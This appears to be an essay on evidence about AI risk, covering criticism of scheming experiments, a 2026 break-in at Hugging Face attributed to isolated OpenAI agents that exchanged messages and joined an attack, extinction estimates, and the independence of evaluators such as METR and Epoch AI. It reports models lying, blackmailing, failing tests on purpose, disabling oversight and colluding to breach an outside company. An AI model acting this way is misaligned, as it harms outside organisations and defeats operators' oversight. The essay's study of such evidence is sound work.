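Some of the most frightening experiments concern *scheming*, the secret and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. Researchers have reported models that lied to a manager about insider trading, blackmailed an employee in a fictional company, or deliberately failed tests. In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

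Those attempts began with great excitement. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs in her first few years, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". But the researchers loved their animals, hoped for fame, and wrote down the most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had expected his own chimpanzee, Nim, to learn language, analysed recordings of Nim's lessons. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace's conclusion went against his own hopes, and funding for the field collapsed after he published it.

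Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming. It relies heavily on striking anecdotes, often lacks proper controls, and describes models in words such as "intention" that assume what the experiment is meant to show. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. When the model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism, the researchers called it scheming. A more ordinary explanation is that the model followed its instructions.

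Researchers can reply that such experiments still reveal something important. Summerfield and colleagues themselves distinguish a model's *capability* to scheme from its *propensity*, or how readily it does so without prompting. An experiment with extreme instructions can establish capability but provides little evidence of propensity, much as a crash test shows what happens to a car in a collision but not how often drivers collide. Such an experiment becomes misleading when researchers or journalists present it as evidence of how models normally behave.

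The comparison with apes is also weak because chimpanzees did not become better at language from one year to the next, while AI models improve every few months. An ability that is doubtful in one model may be obvious in its successor. Summerfield and colleagues list reasons to think scheming possible, such as the many accounts of human deception in the models' training data, and say they want better methods because the risk is serious. They work for an institute that exists to study such risks, so they had little to gain from doubting the evidence for one of them.

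### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not begin as an experiment on scheming. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. A company that stores other people's code has nothing to gain from admitting a break-in, and Hugging Face was not trying to make OpenAI's models look powerful, so its disclosure is good evidence that the attack took place.

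OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible. This claim also went against the company's interests, since it led to a Senate inquiry and contributed to delays in the company's work. OpenAI is very unlikely to have planned the inquiry, though a critic could still say that the story advertised the agents' abilities.

METR then published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 26, 2026), which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

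The last finding is less certain than the others. Investigators can count messages, but to judge what the agents were trying to do, they have to interpret the agents' written reasoning, which may not be the real cause of their behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models often changed their answers after receiving a hint, but mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of those cases.

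The attack answers part of the criticism of scheming research, because no researcher staged it to see whether the agents would misbehave. It shows that AI agents can work together to do something their operators forbid, and harm an outside organisation in the process. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so they had been told to attack something. The attack doesn't show that agents doing office work would turn to hacking, or that these agents wanted power over people.

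### Estimates of extinction

Nobody can run this kind of check on Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for the next decade, or on the similar figures in the AI Impacts survey. We can judge a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on the days when she gave a 10% chance of rain. But extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record that the forecast was right.

We would also learn very little from surviving. Suppose a reader thinks the true risk of extinction over the next decade is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The chance of surviving the decade is 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. After surviving it, the reader should still think the higher figure had about a 48% chance of being right.

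Researchers can, however, test some of the premises behind such an estimate. Most arguments that AI could cause human extinction assume that AI systems will become much more capable than people, that some will pursue goals their developers did not intend, and that people will fail to notice or stop them. They also assume that these systems could cause harm on an enormous scale, and that they would go on to kill everyone. If each premise had a 63% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 10%. If new evidence lowered one of them to 30%, the total would fall to about 5%. These numbers are invented, and a disaster could also happen in some other way, but a forecaster who published their premises and the probability of each would give others something to check.

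Outsiders already test the first premise when they evaluate new models. Better experiments on scheming, with the control conditions Summerfield and colleagues ask for, would test the second. To test the third, a developer could let outsiders hide misbehaving agents among ordinary ones and see how many its monitors catch. The AI Security Institute plans to add active defenders to its simulated networks, which would show more about the harm AI could do through hacking. Larger laboratory trials with current models would show more about the harm it could do through biology.

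The results could change an estimate a great deal without settling it. If monitors caught every misbehaving agent in 2027, a pessimist could answer that more capable agents would learn to evade them, and no test of today's systems can rule that out. The last premise is even harder to test, because nobody can safely find out what a system would do after people had lost control of it. So two people who accept every result described here could still give estimates of the chance of extinction that differ tenfold.

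## Who counts as an independent checker

An *independent check* is a test of a claim, done by people who do not gain from the result and are free to publish it. Few checks of AI models fully meet this standard. Outsiders can seldom test a new model unless its developer gives them access, and somebody has to pay for their time. A checker can also be independent in only some respects. METR, for instance, takes no money from AI companies but needs their permission to access unreleased models.

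### Conditions of independence

A checker who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and even moderate leniency makes a check much less informative. In the earlier example, a reader who thought a claim 20% likely raised that to 82% after the model passed a check that passes 5% of the models that should fail. If leniency raised that rate to 30%, a pass would raise the reader's belief to only 43%.

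Access can influence a checker as money can, because a developer that dislikes a report can refuse to share its next model early. Epoch AI avoided this problem by testing the public version of o3, but its result came four months after OpenAI's announcement.

An honest checker may still mislead the public if it needs the developer's approval to publish. If five evaluators each run one test and the developer approves only a favourable report, that misleads readers as much as if the developer had run all five tests and announced only the best result. A developer that chooses what evaluators test can also steer them towards its strengths without influencing any result.

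Personal ties are harder to avoid. Elizabeth Barnes of METR says the organization has to compete with the leading AI companies for staff, because judging the companies' safety arguments takes people who could work for them. An employee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to please it, even if METR itself does not.

All these conditions matter less if other people can repeat the test, as they can with a Lean proof, because those people would probably expose a biased checker. If nobody else can repeat it, readers have to trust the checker, so its donors, friends and beliefs become relevant.

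### Four checkers

METR relies on donations and refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies. It has not accepted money from the companies either, but they give it "significant free tokens", so it can run their models without paying. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

The British government pays for the UK AI Security Institute, so no developer can cut its budget. But a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country has a reason not to offend them, and the institute relied on Anthropic for early access to Mythos. The institute also helps fund METR, so the two are not completely separate.

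ARC Prize takes money from the companies it tests, and announced that five AI developers were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3. Its testing policy is meant to limit this conflict of interest. Board members and staff with a personal interest in a developer must stay out of decisions about testing its models. For a model tested before release, ARC Prize promises to publish the results within 30 days of the release, and sponsors can't delay or edit them. Three academics review the policy, but not each result.

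Under ARC Prize's policy, sponsors also get no special influence over the development of its benchmarks. That is harder to reconcile with a March 2026 version of its *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, which offered selected donors the chance to join advisory groups "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria". The same version listed Andreessen Horowitz as a donor, without giving the amount. A donor that helped to shape a benchmark could favour the abilities its own models have, even if ARC Prize then scored every model fairly.

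Epoch AI received most of its money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, according to FeedBagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark.

| Checker | Who pays | Access to models | Control over publication | Can outsiders repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; AI companies supply free tokens | Developers grant it for unreleased models | Developers can redact confidential details | Not if the evidence is confidential |
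| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Developers grant it before release | Publishes its own results | Only with its simulated networks and the same model |
| Epoch AI (FrontierMath) | OpenAI, for the problems | Can test released models | Free to publish scores, but not to share OpenAI's problems | Not without the problems |
| ARC Prize | Donors, including AI companies | Developers grant it before release | Sponsors have no veto or right to delay | Yes for public tasks, no for hidden ones |

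The last column involves a trade-off between letting everyone repeat a test exactly and keeping the answers from developers. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and recordings of the games, but it hides the tasks that count toward the score because a company that knew them could train a model on them.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for a test and can see the answers. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. Under their agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and didn't receive it until shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score on December 20. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but not that OpenAI could see many of the problems and solutions.

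OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became widely known in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that Epoch had not told the contributing mathematicians about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or use common online editing tools. The post's author believed that most of them expected the questions and answers to stay fully private. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said that six major contributors had not known that OpenAI would have access other companies lacked. TechCrunch (2025) reported that most of the six weren't sure they would have contributed had they known.

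Epoch AI explained its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch was still finalising those 50, the *holdout set*, and Bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the set did not exist yet. It therefore couldn't have been used in December to check whether access to the solutions had helped o3.

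Epoch also admitted that its agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, so it was responsible for not telling them. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. The holdout set was the more useful change, since it lets Epoch compare a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have.

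None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Epoch later published the much lower score for the released model, against its sponsor's interests. But a developer with the answers could inflate its score without the tester's help, so Epoch's honesty could not have guaranteed a fair result.

### Evaluators who fear AI

Critics such as Bass say that evaluators depend on the same donors as the campaigners who warn about AI. The two groups do share donors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all listed in the earlier table of AI safety funders. METR also says that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and colleagues who all expect danger may read ambiguous evidence as a sign of it.

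METR replies that money from outside the industry helps to keep its research accurate. That answers the suspicion that it favours AI companies, but not that it favours its donors' views. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, gives a better answer in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and can't easily tell whether a model that does well on a safety benchmark has merely learned to game it. She therefore wants the evidence about risk to be public, because nobody can develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment". If evaluators publish their evidence, a critic who distrusts their beliefs can interpret it differently.

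Evaluators have also published findings that were inconvenient for their own side. METR's *Why donate?* describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. That result was unwelcome to companies selling the tools and to anyone arguing that AI was about to transform its own development. Summerfield and his colleagues at the AI Security Institute criticised the evidence for scheming, one of the safety community's main fears. These examples show that evaluators can publish inconvenient findings despite shared beliefs, but not how often they avoided a question because they disliked the likely answer.

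### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic tested how much an evaluator can tell the public about confidential evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data.

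METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index of AI abilities, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast. When METR included other developers' models, that figure fell to 1.4.

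METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the removed evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

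McCandlish's reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the analysis because of the redactions, so METR's interests matter. Its donors worry about fast progress, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to investors who wanted fast progress. Neither had an obvious reason to object to a high estimate, although acceleration was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. METR included the lower figures, which is some evidence that it was trying to be fair.

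The review METR published the same day is more persuasive in this respect because it contained something unwelcome to each side. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but also said that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

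### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to place evaluators inside their companies for longer periods. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

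Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may relax this requirement after the review. While the requirement stands, a favourable report from SecureBio would be weaker evidence than one from METR, even if SecureBio's work were just as good.

Money is a bigger concern with Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but has discussed trials in which nonprofits would use their own money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.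 Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it could lose a valuable partner if its report were harsh.

OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers.

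Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

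Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might sell itself to OpenAI would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, she said, so they may never learn what staff are worried about. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other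 employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If that is true, permission to interview employees is less useful than it appears.

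### From voluntary audits to required ones

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its programme supports its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. The accord encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It is voluntary, so companies can choose their own evaluators and stop cooperating with them. CNBC reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund evaluators, how much access to give them or whom they should report to.

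Illinois will require audits from 2028. When an audit is legally required, a developer can't cancel it because it expects bad news, as it could under any of the voluntary arrangements. But the requirement doesn't by itself make the auditor independent. Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors, and an AI developer with the same power could avoid evaluators known for being strict. Legislators could prevent this by charging developers a fee and letting a public body choose the evaluators. They would also have to decide how much of each audit to make public, since a developer could otherwise announce that it had passed and keep the auditor's criticisms private.
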